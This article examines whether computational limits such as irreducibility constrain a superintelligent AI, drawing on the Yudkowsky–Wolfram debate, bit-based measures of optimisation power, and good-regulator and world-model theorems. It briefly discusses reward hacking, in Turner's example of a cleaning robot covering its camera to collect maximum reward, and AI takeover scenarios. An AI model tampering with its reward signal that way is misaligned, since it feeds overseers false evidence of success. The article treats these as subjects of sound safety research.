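# Computational Limits on What an Optimising AI Can Predict and Control

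## The disagreement and the ideas it rests on

Computational limits are bounds on what any reasoner, human or machine, can work out with the time, energy and information it has. They matter because much of the worry about very capable AI rests on the assumption that it could predict events, and bring about the ones it favours, far better than people can. In November 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released a conversation of four hours and 19 minutes between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram, who take opposing views of that assumption. The programme's listing for *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) shows that they began with optimisation and what AI systems can do, and within seven minutes had turned to the limits of intelligence and computational irreducibility. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result with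 much less work than running it step by step.

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and, as Big Think notes, helped define the alignment problem, which is how to make sure that AI systems much smarter than people share human values. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (MIRI, 2025) describes two decades of technical research on that problem, up to about 2022, and then a turn towards raising the alarm. Yudkowsky's warning, quoted in *AI #90* (2024), an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, is "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies." Wolfram is a physicist, computer scientist and businessman. Walker, in *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm*, introduces him as the head of Wolfram Research, the creator of the mathematical software Mathematica and the author of *A New Kind of Science* (2002), which sets out irreducibility at length.

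According to the programme's summary, Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, mainly because alignment is hard and systems may develop goals that diverge from human values. Wolfram acknowledged potential risks, but he wanted first to understand what computational systems fundamentally are, and he questioned whether AI would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. In the summary, he does not argue that limits on computation make AI safe, and the three segments whose titles refer to such limits last about 23 minutes in total. MIRI (2025) reported in its newsletter that Wolfram ended the conversation not yet convinced that AI development will cause extinction, but "convincible".

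### Optimisers and superintelligence

An optimiser is a system or process that pushes outcomes towards those that rank high in some preference ordering, a ranking from better to worse. A chess program pushes the board towards positions in which it wins. Natural selection, which has no mind, pushes organisms towards leaving more descendants. Yudkowsky measures the strength of the push in bits, by how small a target the process hits among all possible outcomes.

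The definition deliberately leaves out desire, and much of the conversation seems to have been about whether a definition can do that. According to Mowshowitz's second-hand account, one question was whether water wants to fall down. Water runs downhill so reliably that it seems to prefer low ground, but it stops in the first hollow it meets, even if a much deeper valley lies just over the ridge, because it cannot go up in order to get further down. A person who wants the water in the valley will dig a channel or fetch a bucket. The more kinds of obstacle a system gets around on the way to the same end, the more useful it is to describe the system in terms of that end.

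*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's post, proposes a practical way to get past the argument about words, which is to draw a circle around whatever steers the world into particular configurations and ask whether people would like those configurations. It then matters little what the thing inside the circle experiences, or whether "wanting" is the right verb.

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Because this definition only compares the AI with people, a machine could meet it and still be unable to solve most of the problems that one could write down.

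### Computation as a count of steps

Computer scientists measure limits on computation by the number of steps a computation takes, where a step is a basic operation such as adding two digits or comparing two symbols. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one after another takes 999 additions. The formula n(n + 1)/2 is a shortcut that gives the same answer, 500,500, with one addition, one multiplication and one division. An irreducible process is one that has no such shortcut.

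A machine can outdo a person by taking each step faster or by finding a method that needs fewer steps. Speed alone often helps little. A combination lock with ten digits on each dial has 10,000 settings if it has four dials. With 30 dials it has 10³⁰, and a machine that tested a billion billion settings a second would need about 32,000 years to try them all. Each extra dial multiplies the work by ten, so a machine ten times as fast can search exactly one more dial in the same time.

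Anyone who wanted to open the shed would use bolt cutters instead of trying combinations. The step count is correct for finding the combination by trial, but it has no bearing on how hard it is to get into the shed.

The count also depends on what tools one allows. Wolfram says in *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025) that language models suit the tasks people do at once, such as telling a cat from a dog, and that neither people nor models manage to run code in their heads. Wolfram adds that a model can call an outside program to run the code. That makes the claim about unaided models much less important, because an AI with a computer, like a person with one, doesn't have to do the computation in its head.

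### Prediction and control

Prediction means working out what will happen before it happens. Control means acting so that a chosen outcome happens. Each is possible without the other. An astronomer can predict the time of an eclipse decades ahead but cannot change it. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees all winter without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and turns the heating on whenever the room gets too cold.

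Control requires some prediction. A thermostat works only because heaters reliably warm rooms, and its designer had to know that. An action that can't be corrected once it has begun requires more prediction. Someone jumping a ditch, for example, has to judge its width before leaving the ground. A limit on prediction therefore restricts long plans that nobody can adjust once they are under way much more than it restricts tasks where the optimiser can check the result of each action before choosing the next.

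An optimiser can also act so that it has less to predict. A person who can't predict where a leaf dropped from a bridge will end up can still carry it to a chosen spot. One suggestion in the discussion under *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* is that a sufficiently determined AI would want to put "all of the atoms on the most predictable path it can dictate". This is speculation about motives, but the method is ordinary. People straighten rivers and fence cattle partly so that they don't have to guess where the water and the animals will go.

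The distinction offers limited reassurance about an AI that only makes predictions, because a forecaster has some control over what happens once people act on its forecasts. The same post disputes that such a system would be safe because people, not the machine, would act. It compares this to trying to stop someone from doing harm by carrying out their instructions for them.

### Three claims that people run together

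Arguments from computational limits tend to slide between these claims:

- There are limits that no intelligence can escape.
- Those limits lie close to what humans can already do.
- The limits would stop an AI from causing a catastrophe.

Few people dispute that limits exist, and the 30-dial lock shows that they do for any machine that has to work by trial and error. Whether humans are already near those limits depends on the task, and on some tasks they are.

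Noughts and crosses has zero headroom, meaning that there is no gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so one can solve it completely by working backwards from the finished boards. Each finished board is a win, a loss or a draw for the player whose turn would come next. An earlier board is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a board that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a board that the opponent wins, and a draw otherwise. Applying these rules back to the empty grid shows that the game is a draw with perfect play. A careful child can learn never to lose, and a superintelligence could only draw against that child, however much computing power it had.

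The example proves less than it seems to, even about noughts and crosses. The zero holds between players who make no mistakes. If the first player opens in a corner, seven of the eight possible replies lose against perfect play, and only the centre keeps the draw. A machine facing tired or inattentive people could therefore open in a corner and win quite often, even though human skill at the game has supposedly peaked. Most tasks also differ from noughts and crosses, and knowing that a task has a ceiling is not enough to work out how high it is. Chess has the same kind of logical ceiling, but it has far too many positions for anyone to label, and programs have long played better than the world champions.

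Wolfram's own writing supports the claim that limits exist for people and machines alike. His *Can AI Solve Science?* appeals to the Principle of Computational Equivalence, by which the computation used to predict a natural system is at most as sophisticated as the system's own. On this view, neither humans nor AIs can systematically "jump ahead" of such a system. Humans and AIs can still differ widely in ability, because equal sophistication concerns which computations a system can eventually carry out, regardless of how long they take. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and patience could reproduce anything a supercomputer does, but too slowly to forecast tomorrow's weather.

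In an interview with the podcast host Keating, Wolfram describes people as living in a kind of prison, made up of what human minds can deal with, and says that a great deal else lies outside it in the space of possible computations. Keating's introduction also attributes to Wolfram the view that even superintelligent AIs may hit hard computational limits. These claims are compatible, because an AI might go well beyond what human minds can deal with and still reach limits of its own.

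The step from computational limits to safety needs the most argument and usually gets the least. Mars Review of Books' *Artificial Intelligence* uses irreducibility as part of a sceptical case against Yudkowsky. It adds that many of the algorithms he proposes look intractable, meaning that they would take far too many steps to run. The reviewer reasons that no system can model the entire external world, so there is always room for improvement. This is true, but it leaves room for AI to improve beyond the present human level. Causing great harm also doesn't require a complete model of the world, since smallpox killed people on an enormous scale without forecasting anything. To get from limits to safety, one would have to show that every practical route to catastrophe requires some computation that the AI can neither do nor avoid.

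The limits also apply to people trying to control an AI. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, warns that any attempt to predict how the history of AI will unfold runs into irreducibility. If he is right, developers cannot count on foreseeing what their systems will do, which tends to support Yudkowsky's complaint rather than answer it. However, *Setting the Demons Loose*, a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability.

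### How listeners judged it

Yudkowsky thought the episode was "a fine conversation" and welcomed the chance to explain points that seldom come up, such as what it means to say that a system is trying for a goal. He also wished for another version, with a scientist who took it for granted that the possible death of everyone on Earth was a big deal and who asked sharp questions with different priorities. Mowshowitz reproduces these remarks but had skipped the episode on advice from Twitter.

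Other listeners were divided, mostly over Wolfram's habit of stopping to ask what a word meant. One, in *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, was "incredibly frustrated" for the first hour but then warmed to the conversation, and found substance in the later exchange about small accidents of machine learning that lead to unwanted behaviour. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter defended the questions as a way of learning in public rather than a statement of belief. Another replied that Wolfram should have done some reading before spending four hours with a specialist. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a post on the blog New Savanna, found the conversation long and rambling but better than expected, and said the two men had connected by the fourth hour. It also called irreducibility an important idea and Wolfram's remarks on it interesting.

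A commenter under *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* disagreed, complaining that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility when Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on it. The commenter hedged this with "not sure", and the hedge seems right. An argument that AI systems will acquire goals their makers did not intend does not require those systems to outrun any irreducible process. But Yudkowsky concludes that such systems would defeat humanity, which requires them to be much better than people at whatever decides the contest. Irreducibility would count against that part of the argument if it kept an AI from gaining such an advantage. Showing that the AI would face a limit is not enough, since its human opponents face the same one.

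## Measuring optimisation in bits

To claim that an AI would be much better than people at getting its way, one needs a method of comparing optimisers that want different things. Yudkowsky sketched one in *Optimization* (2008) and set it out more fully a few weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering and a measure over the possible outcomes, meaning a rule for how much of the whole each outcome makes up. Where the outcomes are separate and finite in number, one can simply count them. The calculation then goes as follows:

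1. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best, allowing ties.
2. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that actually happened, including that one.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of this share and put a minus sign in front.

As a formula:

optimisation power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of all outcomes)

Suppose there are eight outcomes and the optimiser gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the share is a quarter and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. Halving the share adds one bit to the score. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable and lets scores from unrelated tasks be added. A process that lands in the top quarter of outcomes in one task and the top eighth in an unrelated one has landed in 1/32 of the joint possibilities,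 which scores 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

Measuring optimisation requires a ranking of outcomes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob's tastes are the reverse, so if a pineapple pizza arrives, Alice has failed and Bob has succeeded. By contrast, anyone can score a forecaster's predictions without knowing what the forecaster wanted, by taking the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

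Choosing the ranking of outcomes after seeing the result can inflate the score. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits for somebody who wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky guards against this by counting the length of the description of what the person wanted. Specifying the sequence takes 30 bits, so assuming that somebody wanted it does not make the result any shorter to describe.

An outcome can also score bits through luck. A gambler who bets on a single number on a roulette wheel with 37 pockets and wins scores 5.2 bits without any skill. But each additional bit halves the chance of reaching a score by luck, so luck almost never produces a score of 50 bits.

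### The drive to the airport

A puzzle about prediction motivates the measure. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction he has no idea which way the friend will go, yet he is confident enough of reaching the airport to rely on the ride to catch a flight.

People usually predict the end of a process by working through its stages, as astronomers do with the planets. Sometimes a formula lets them skip to the end, but the same formula gives the middle stages just as easily. The passenger can predict the end of the journey but not the middle, and he doesn't even need to know where in the city it starts. He does need to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the streets.

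Readers objected that a pinball's path is also unpredictable, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. The reply in the comments was that one can work this out from how the ball moves at each bumper, without mentioning a goal. The ball stops at an obstacle that a driver would go around, just as water stays in a hollow. Another reader saw nothing remarkable to explain, because a thermostat also produces a steady result from actions that nobody can predict. That seems right, but it doesn't invalidate the measure.

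Suppose the car passes 20 junctions with three ways to go at each, which makes about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns. If 1,000 of those get the car to the airport in time, about one sequence in 3.5 million succeeds, so a driver who arrives in time has achieved nearly 22 bits of optimisation.

### Equal scores from unequal work

A combination lock with six dials has a million settings, and one of them opens it. Anyone who opens it has hit the best of a million equally likely outcomes, which scores log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits. How they did it makes no difference to the score:

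- Someone who tries settings at random, without keeping track, needs about a million tries on average.
- Someone who works through the settings in order needs half a million on average, and never more than a million.
- Someone who can put yes-or-no questions to the lock's owner can start with "Is it below 500,000?" and halve the range each time. Twenty questions are enough, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.
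- Someone who finds the combination on a sticky note needs one try.

Blind trial takes 50,000 times as many steps as halving. But halving works only because the owner answers questions, and a lock that either opens or stays shut provides far less information per try. The amount of computation therefore depends on the search method and on how much information the environment provides, and the formula includes neither.

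Yudkowsky had seen this problem, and in *Optimization* he suggests measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. He wanted a measure that would rate natural selection as stupid by human standards. Natural selection has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it needed vastly more time and material than engineers use. For the lock, this measure gives about one bit per question for halving and 0.00002 bits per try for blind trial.

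The economist Robin Hanson replied that dividing by resources made little sense and preferred a production function, which describes how output varies with each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving" and gave a counterexample in which one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are identical, but the second mind is probably far better designed. Its target is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times smaller, whereas a blind searcher who doubles the number of tries gains only one bit. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one optimiser beats another if it does better with the same resources. He did not think market prices could solve this problem, since somebody has to do the valuing.

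The argument came back in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a discussion thread in which one participant complained that exhaustive search, though brain-dead, gets the top score when resources are unlimited. The person who started the thread answered that the score applies to a whole system in its actual situation, including its hardware and its deadline. A machine that will be destroyed within a year scores zero if it is still searching when the time runs out, because it has achieved nothing. This answer works, but it means that one cannot score an algorithm alone, or carry a score over from a slow computer to a fast one.

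A harder case in the same thread compares a subtraction puzzle with a logic puzzle. In the subtraction puzzle, the solver gets two numbers and must find the number that, added to the first, gives the second. In the logic puzzle, the solver gets a long formula and must set each variable to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The puzzles can be chosen so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either, say one in 2¹⁰⁰. Both solutions then score 100 bits, even though a pocket calculator can do the subtraction and no known method is fast for every such formula.

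Yudkowsky replied to a similar example, in which the task is to produce ten million binary digits with no two neighbours different. Only two strings qualify, all ones or all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a programmer can manage it in a few lines. He said the puzzle looks easy because people spot the short method at once. A solver who could only submit random strings to a sealed box that answered pass or fail would find it harder than producing a pleasant song in the same number of digits, because far more strings make a pleasant song. He concluded that people should build the notion of an impressive solution from the simpler notion of an improbable one. That is a fair defence of the definition, but the score doesn't show which short methods exist, and anyone asking what a real machine can do with limited computing power needs to know that.

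Checkers illustrates the other extreme, which is to define optimisation in terms of effort. A team led by Jonathan Schaeffer solved the game in 2007, proving that it is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. According to *Checker is solved*, the game has 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* describes the work as an 18-year task. A program that holds the solution just follows it, much as water runs downhill. Yudkowsky pointed out that perfect checkers would therefore require no optimisation under an effort-based definition, which he evidently found absurd. A later commenter added that someone may still have had to optimise to find the solution.

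In this case the optimising mostly happened during those 18 years. Anyone counting resources must decide whether to include the resources used to build the player or only those used to run it. The same choice arises with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers built it once, but it had to search afresh in every game.

### Choosing a baseline

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely in the absence of an optimiser, which they seldom are. Yudkowsky allows for this by measuring improbability against a prior that describes the unoptimised probabilities. Matt MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calls this the default distribution, which is what one would expect to happen if the optimiser did nothing or took some standard action. The score then becomes:

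optimisation power = −log₂ (default probability of doing at least as well)

A score of 2 bits now means that the default chance of doing this well was one in four.

The score depends heavily on the default distribution and on the list of outcomes. Suppose a person wants a light off and turns the dimmer to zero. If the dimmer has eight settings, all equally likely by default, this scores 3 bits. If it has 1,024 equally likely settings, the same action scores 10 bits.

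One commenter on MacDermott's post observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A plain count of outcomes doesn't capture this difference. A default distribution can, but only if we already know how likely tacos are in each place. The commenter called working out that distribution "the entire problem, basically".

Others objected to making the score depend on what an observer believes. If the passenger is 99% sure of reaching the airport, the arrival scores only about 0.01 bits against the passenger's own expectations. The defence is that the score should measure how surprising the arrival would be if no optimiser were at work. This is easy to imagine for a car, which could turn at random, but it is much less clear what to imagine in place of a government or a market.

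Yudkowsky also described how people unknowingly use a baseline of roughly human level when they judge a machine, because they give no credit for solutions they find obvious. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said AI had made no progress. A weak club player and a world champion both have enormous scores when measured against random moves, but only the champion does when measured against the club player's typical results.

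### Attempts at a better measure

The 2008 score also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. An AI that finds a solution ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one, but only slightly better, is "not one to fear", according to the opening post of *How to measure optimisation power*. A reply in the thread attributes the small gain to the task, which may leave little room for improvement. If solutions have values between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99, one bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and the next hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

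Most later proposals replace the ranking with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the optimiser prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) explains why a ranking is not enough. Suppose one agent gets the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise, while another gets the second best nine times in ten and the fourth best otherwise. A ranking alone can't settle which agent is doing better. One also can't average ranks over time if the world improves, slips back and improves again. Alex Altair, who has worked on similar measures, replied that averaging over time is never necessary because only the later state matters.

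Utilities, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit, so a sensible measure of optimisation must stay the same if we double every utility or add ten to each. To solve this, MacDermott's first attempt is to measure every utility from the worst outcome, then calculate the fraction of the default expected utility above that minimum that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

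Take four equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best supplies 3 of the total of 6, so reaching it scores 1 bit. Now add to the list an outcome with a utility of −1,000 that can't happen. Measured from there, the four utilities become 1,000 to 1,003, the best supplies almost exactly a quarter, and the score rises to 2 bits. An impossible disaster has doubled it. (MacDermott describes the effect as pushing the score towards zero, but the arithmetic pushes it towards the score from the plain ranking.)

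*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also examines John Wentworth's proposal to convert utilities into probabilities, so that maximising utility amounts to minimising a description length in bits. MacDermott shows that an action's extra bits then equal its extra units of expected utility. The number of bits therefore has no fixed meaning, because doubling the utilities doubles it.

Three months later, a follow-up post listed the conditions a good measure should satisfy. In that post, an action means a probability distribution over outcomes.

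- **Continuity:** small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- **Scaling:** multiplying all utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
- **Translation:** adding a constant to all utilities makes no difference.
- **Zero:** an action that leaves expected utility where it was scores nothing.
- **Monotonicity:** an action with higher expected utility always gets a higher score.
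- **Linearity:** a random mixture of two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.

The post adds a seventh, informal condition, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. It then proves that a measure meets the first six conditions if and only if it is expected utility, shifted and rescaled. Linearity makes a gamble's score an average of its outcomes' scores. Monotonicity makes those scores rank all gambles as the utilities do, so by a standard theorem the scores are the utilities, shifted and rescaled. The zero condition fixes where the scale starts.

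So the six are consistent with one another, but together they leave little hope of learning anything beyond what expected utility already gives. The proof leaves a small gap, because the choice of scale could still depend on the default distribution in an informative way.

Yudkowsky's measure satisfies scaling, translation and linearity but fails the other three properties. The failure of monotonicity is the most awkward. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, getting the middle one for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the worst and the best has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. Training a system to raise its score would therefore reward gambles like this one, even though they lower expected utility.

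Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up linearity. His measure scores an optimiser by the size of the smallest shift in probabilities away from the default that would have done at least as well as its action, so any extra shift that brings no improvement adds nothing to the score. With a matching penalty for making things worse, this meets the other five formal requirements. Oddly, though, the formula as written in the post gives infinitely many bits for reaching the single best outcome with certainty.

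Later work has mostly addressed questions other than how to measure optimisation in bits. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) defined a measure of how well assuming a goal explains a system's decisions, and tested their algorithms in small experiments. Their measure concerns whether a system is pursuing a goal, which is separate from how much it achieves. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists precise definitions of goal and belief as open problems. In the meantime it points to the time horizon, the highest task difficulty at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. This is much easier to measure than bits of optimisation, because testers only have to set tasks and observe the results.

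### Achieved and achievable

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems, and treats the measure as an ideal to approximate. He gives the example of a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the possible arrangements of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would be a car, so its designers hit an extremely small target. He calls the car optimised but not optimal, because some possible designs are faster, safer and cheaper to run.

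The score measures how far a result is above chance, so it can't show how far the result falls short of the best possible one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures that shortfall directly. It compares the moves that language-model agents make on a grid with those of the optimal policy, the rule that picks the best move from every square. The agents fell further short on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles, and their accuracy dropped steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. This comparison is possible only because a computer can work out the best possible play on a grid.

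*Measuring Optimization Power* implies a maximum score, the logarithm of the number of outcomes. For the six-dial lock, this is 19.9 bits regardless of who opens it. But the maximum depends on which outcomes somebody chose to list, and a longer list would raise it without making anyone more capable. The list may also include outcomes that no sequence of actions could bring about.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimising power as a number that can rise without limit. At zero, the probabilities of different states are unchanged, and as the number grows, they concentrate on the states the agent values most. This definition leaves open whether a physical machine could reach arbitrarily high optimising power. Suppose an optimiser scores 10 bits on a task with a million possible outcomes. About 977 outcomes are then at least as good as the one it reached, but we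 can't tell from the score whether any optimiser could reach a better one.

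## What optimisation reveals about a system

A score in bits measures what a system has already done, but arguments about dangerous AI concern what it will do in situations nobody has seen yet. People therefore infer future success from past success, great ability from a demanding training objective, a model of the world from competence, or a general ability to steer events from success on hard problems. All of these inferences need premises that usually go unstated.

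### From one success to the next

A thermostat may keep a room within a degree of 20°C all winter. If an unheated room would be that close in only one hour out of four, each hour counts as 2 bits of optimisation, and 1,000 hours count as 2,000 bits if we generously treat them as independent trials. This score is not evidence that the thermostat could control humidity, or cool the same room in August. The thermostat succeeds because somebody else designed a system with a sensor, a switch and a heater strong enough for the room, and it succeeds only while that system stays intact. For example, a lit candle under the sensor would keep the heating off while the room froze.

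Natural selection has produced things as different as wings, eyes, venom and resistance to new antibiotics. It requires organisms that vary, that pass on their variations, and that leave more or fewer descendants because of them. Those conditions aren't specific to wings, so the process carries over to new problems. Someone who knew only that selection had produced wings and eyes would have had good reason to expect it to produce resistance to a new drug.

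But that record makes natural selection look more capable than it is, because we mostly see the survivors. The great majority of species that ever lived are extinct, though selection acted on all of them. Selection can usually reach a new design only through small steps that each help, or at least do little harm, and it needs enough generations to take them. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes goes through about 1.3 million generations in 50 years. Elephants, at roughly 25 years a generation, go through two. An environmental change that bacteria adapt to easily can therefore wipe out elephants, even though natural selection acts on both.

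To expect another success, one has to believe that whatever produced the earlier ones is still operating and can reach the new target. One also has to know how many failures went unrecorded. A record from varied conditions is better evidence than a long record from a single setting. For example, observing a heating controller for one winter in each of ten houses reveals more about how it would do in a new building than observing it for ten winters in one house.

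### From training objective to ability

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model reads the start of a document and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model to give more probability to the token that actually came next. People wrote most of the text, and in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that a perfect predictor would be cleverer than they are, because predicting what somebody will write can take more skill than writing it.

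Suppose a person multiplies 89 by 97 and writes "8,633 = 89 × 97". The writer only had to multiply, but a predictor that has read only as far as the equals sign must find the factors of 8,633. If the factors have a thousand digits each, a computer can still multiply them easily, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find them from their product. Yudkowsky's own example is a hash, a code that anyone can compute from a text but that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. He also mentions the results sections of scientific papers. The scientists ran an experiment and wrote down what happened, but a predictor that has read only the methods has to work out the outcome.

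The argument establishes that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but not how far training will get. A demanding objective does not guarantee a system that can meet it, just as setting a high-jump bar at five metres does not mean anyone can clear it.

Training is likely to fall short with hashes because the usual method, gradient descent, makes many small adjustments, each in a direction that slightly improves the predictions. A model that is a tenth of the way to inverting a good hash predicts no better than one that hasn't started, so gradient descent has no improvement to follow. The gain would also be tiny. If one token in a million belongs to such a passage, and inverting the hash would save 10 bits on each, the average improvement is 0.00001 bits per token. Yudkowsky's claim was about the difficulty of the task, and he acknowledged that GPT-4 was still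 less capable than a person in many ways.

Measurements of how well a model predicts text are also not enough to establish what it can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing models by log-perplexity, the average negative log probability that a model assigns to the actual next token. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, despite being almost three years apart. It credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to later stages of training and to models that reason at length before answering. The comparison is rough, because models divide text into tokens differently and OpenAI had little unseen text to test on. Commenting on the graph of these scores, Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear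 at which score. This is a fair criticism of forecasters, and it is also a reason to doubt that a model's abilities can be inferred from its training objective.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes the related inference that a system trained by reinforcement learning will try to get as much reward as possible. In this kind of training, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and is adjusted so that the computations behind well-rewarded actions are more likely to recur. Turner argues that reward shapes the system during training, but the system need not represent it or aim at it.

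A cleaning robot that gets reward whenever its camera shows a clean floor could get the maximum forever by covering the lens with a picture of a clean floor. But if it never tries this during training, nothing reinforces the trick, and training instead strengthens habits for finding and removing dirt. The robot then falls permanently short of the highest possible reward. Turner's argument is mostly about the goals of trained systems, but it also bears on their ability, because this kind of training can only strengthen behaviour that the system has already produced. The argument doesn't rule out a system that does pursue reward. A robot that pursued reward and could predict the effect of covering the lens might cover it at the first opportunity.

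### From competence to a world model

A system that keeps achieving its goals in a complicated environment seems to need information about that environment. A world model is information inside a system from which one can predict the effects of the system's actions. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claimed to prove that good control requires a world model. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports that the paper has more than 1,700 citations.

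*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes a regulator that receives the state of a system and picks an action. The state and the action together determine an output. The regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the output as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outputs are, and it is zero if the output never varies.

For the proof, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to output A and sometimes one that leads to output B. If A is at least as common as B overall, always choosing A in that state makes the outputs less spread out. The best regulator therefore produces a single output from each state. Where two actions would both produce that output, the simplest regulator uses only one. The result is a rule that assigns one action to each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

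However, the rule may assign the same action to every state, as a doorstop does, so following it need not involve any knowledge of the system. The definition of success is also odd, because a regulator that holds a room at a steady 50 degrees counts as just as successful as one that holds it at 20. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

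*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defends the claim that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates, but changes what "model" means. It defines a good set of combined states of agent and environment, in all of which the agent's task is going well. The agent regulates its environment if some non-empty part of the good set is closed, meaning that once the pair is in that part it never leaves. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states the closed part pairs with it. The paper proves that these beliefs update consistently as the agent acts and receives signals. The updates can be informative, as when a detective eliminates suspects one by one, but they can also be trivial, as with a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so a single belief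 that never changes.

This theorem applies to every good regulator, but it implies little about what any of them can do. The observer chooses the good set and the interpretation, and even a trivial model satisfies the theorem.

Showing that an agent has a substantial model requires assuming more than success at one task. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) assumes that the agent keeps doing well when its environment changes. The paper describes the environment as a network of causes and effects, and changes it by intervening on its variables, for instance by fixing the value of one. The agent is told what has changed but gets no chance to practise. It must do well after every such intervention on any variable, and after any random mixture of interventions.

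A simple case shows how the proof works. Carrying an umbrella gains the agent 3 points if it rains and loses it 1 point if it stays dry, so the best choice is to carry one whenever the chance of rain is above a quarter. An experimenter who doesn't know the chance of rain tells the agent, "With probability q, I will prevent any rain today." If the usual chance is p, the new chance is (1 − q)p. The experimenter raises q and finds that the agent leaves the umbrella at home once q passes one half. At that point (1 − ½)p must equal a quarter, so p is one half. The experimenter has learned the chance of rain only by watching the agent. Repeating this with interventions on other variables, such as air pressure, reveals which variables cause which.

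Richens and Everitt prove that the method recovers the full causal network behind the agent's payoff in almost all environments, except finely balanced ones in which a variable happens to make no difference to the expected payoff. An agent that is slightly worse than optimal yields an approximate network, which may miss weak causal links. The network's maximum error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall while the shortfall is small. The main restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment, as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. The result therefore covers diagnosis and forecasting but leaves out most of what people mean by control. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to decisions that do affect the environment.

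Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem for agents whose actions do change the environment. Its assumptions are:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The probabilities that govern the effects of actions stay the same over time.
- The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other.
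- The agent never chooses at random.
- For every goal made up of at most n subgoals in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The result depends mostly on the last assumption. Here δ is the agent's failure rate relative to a perfect agent, and n is the depth of the goals.

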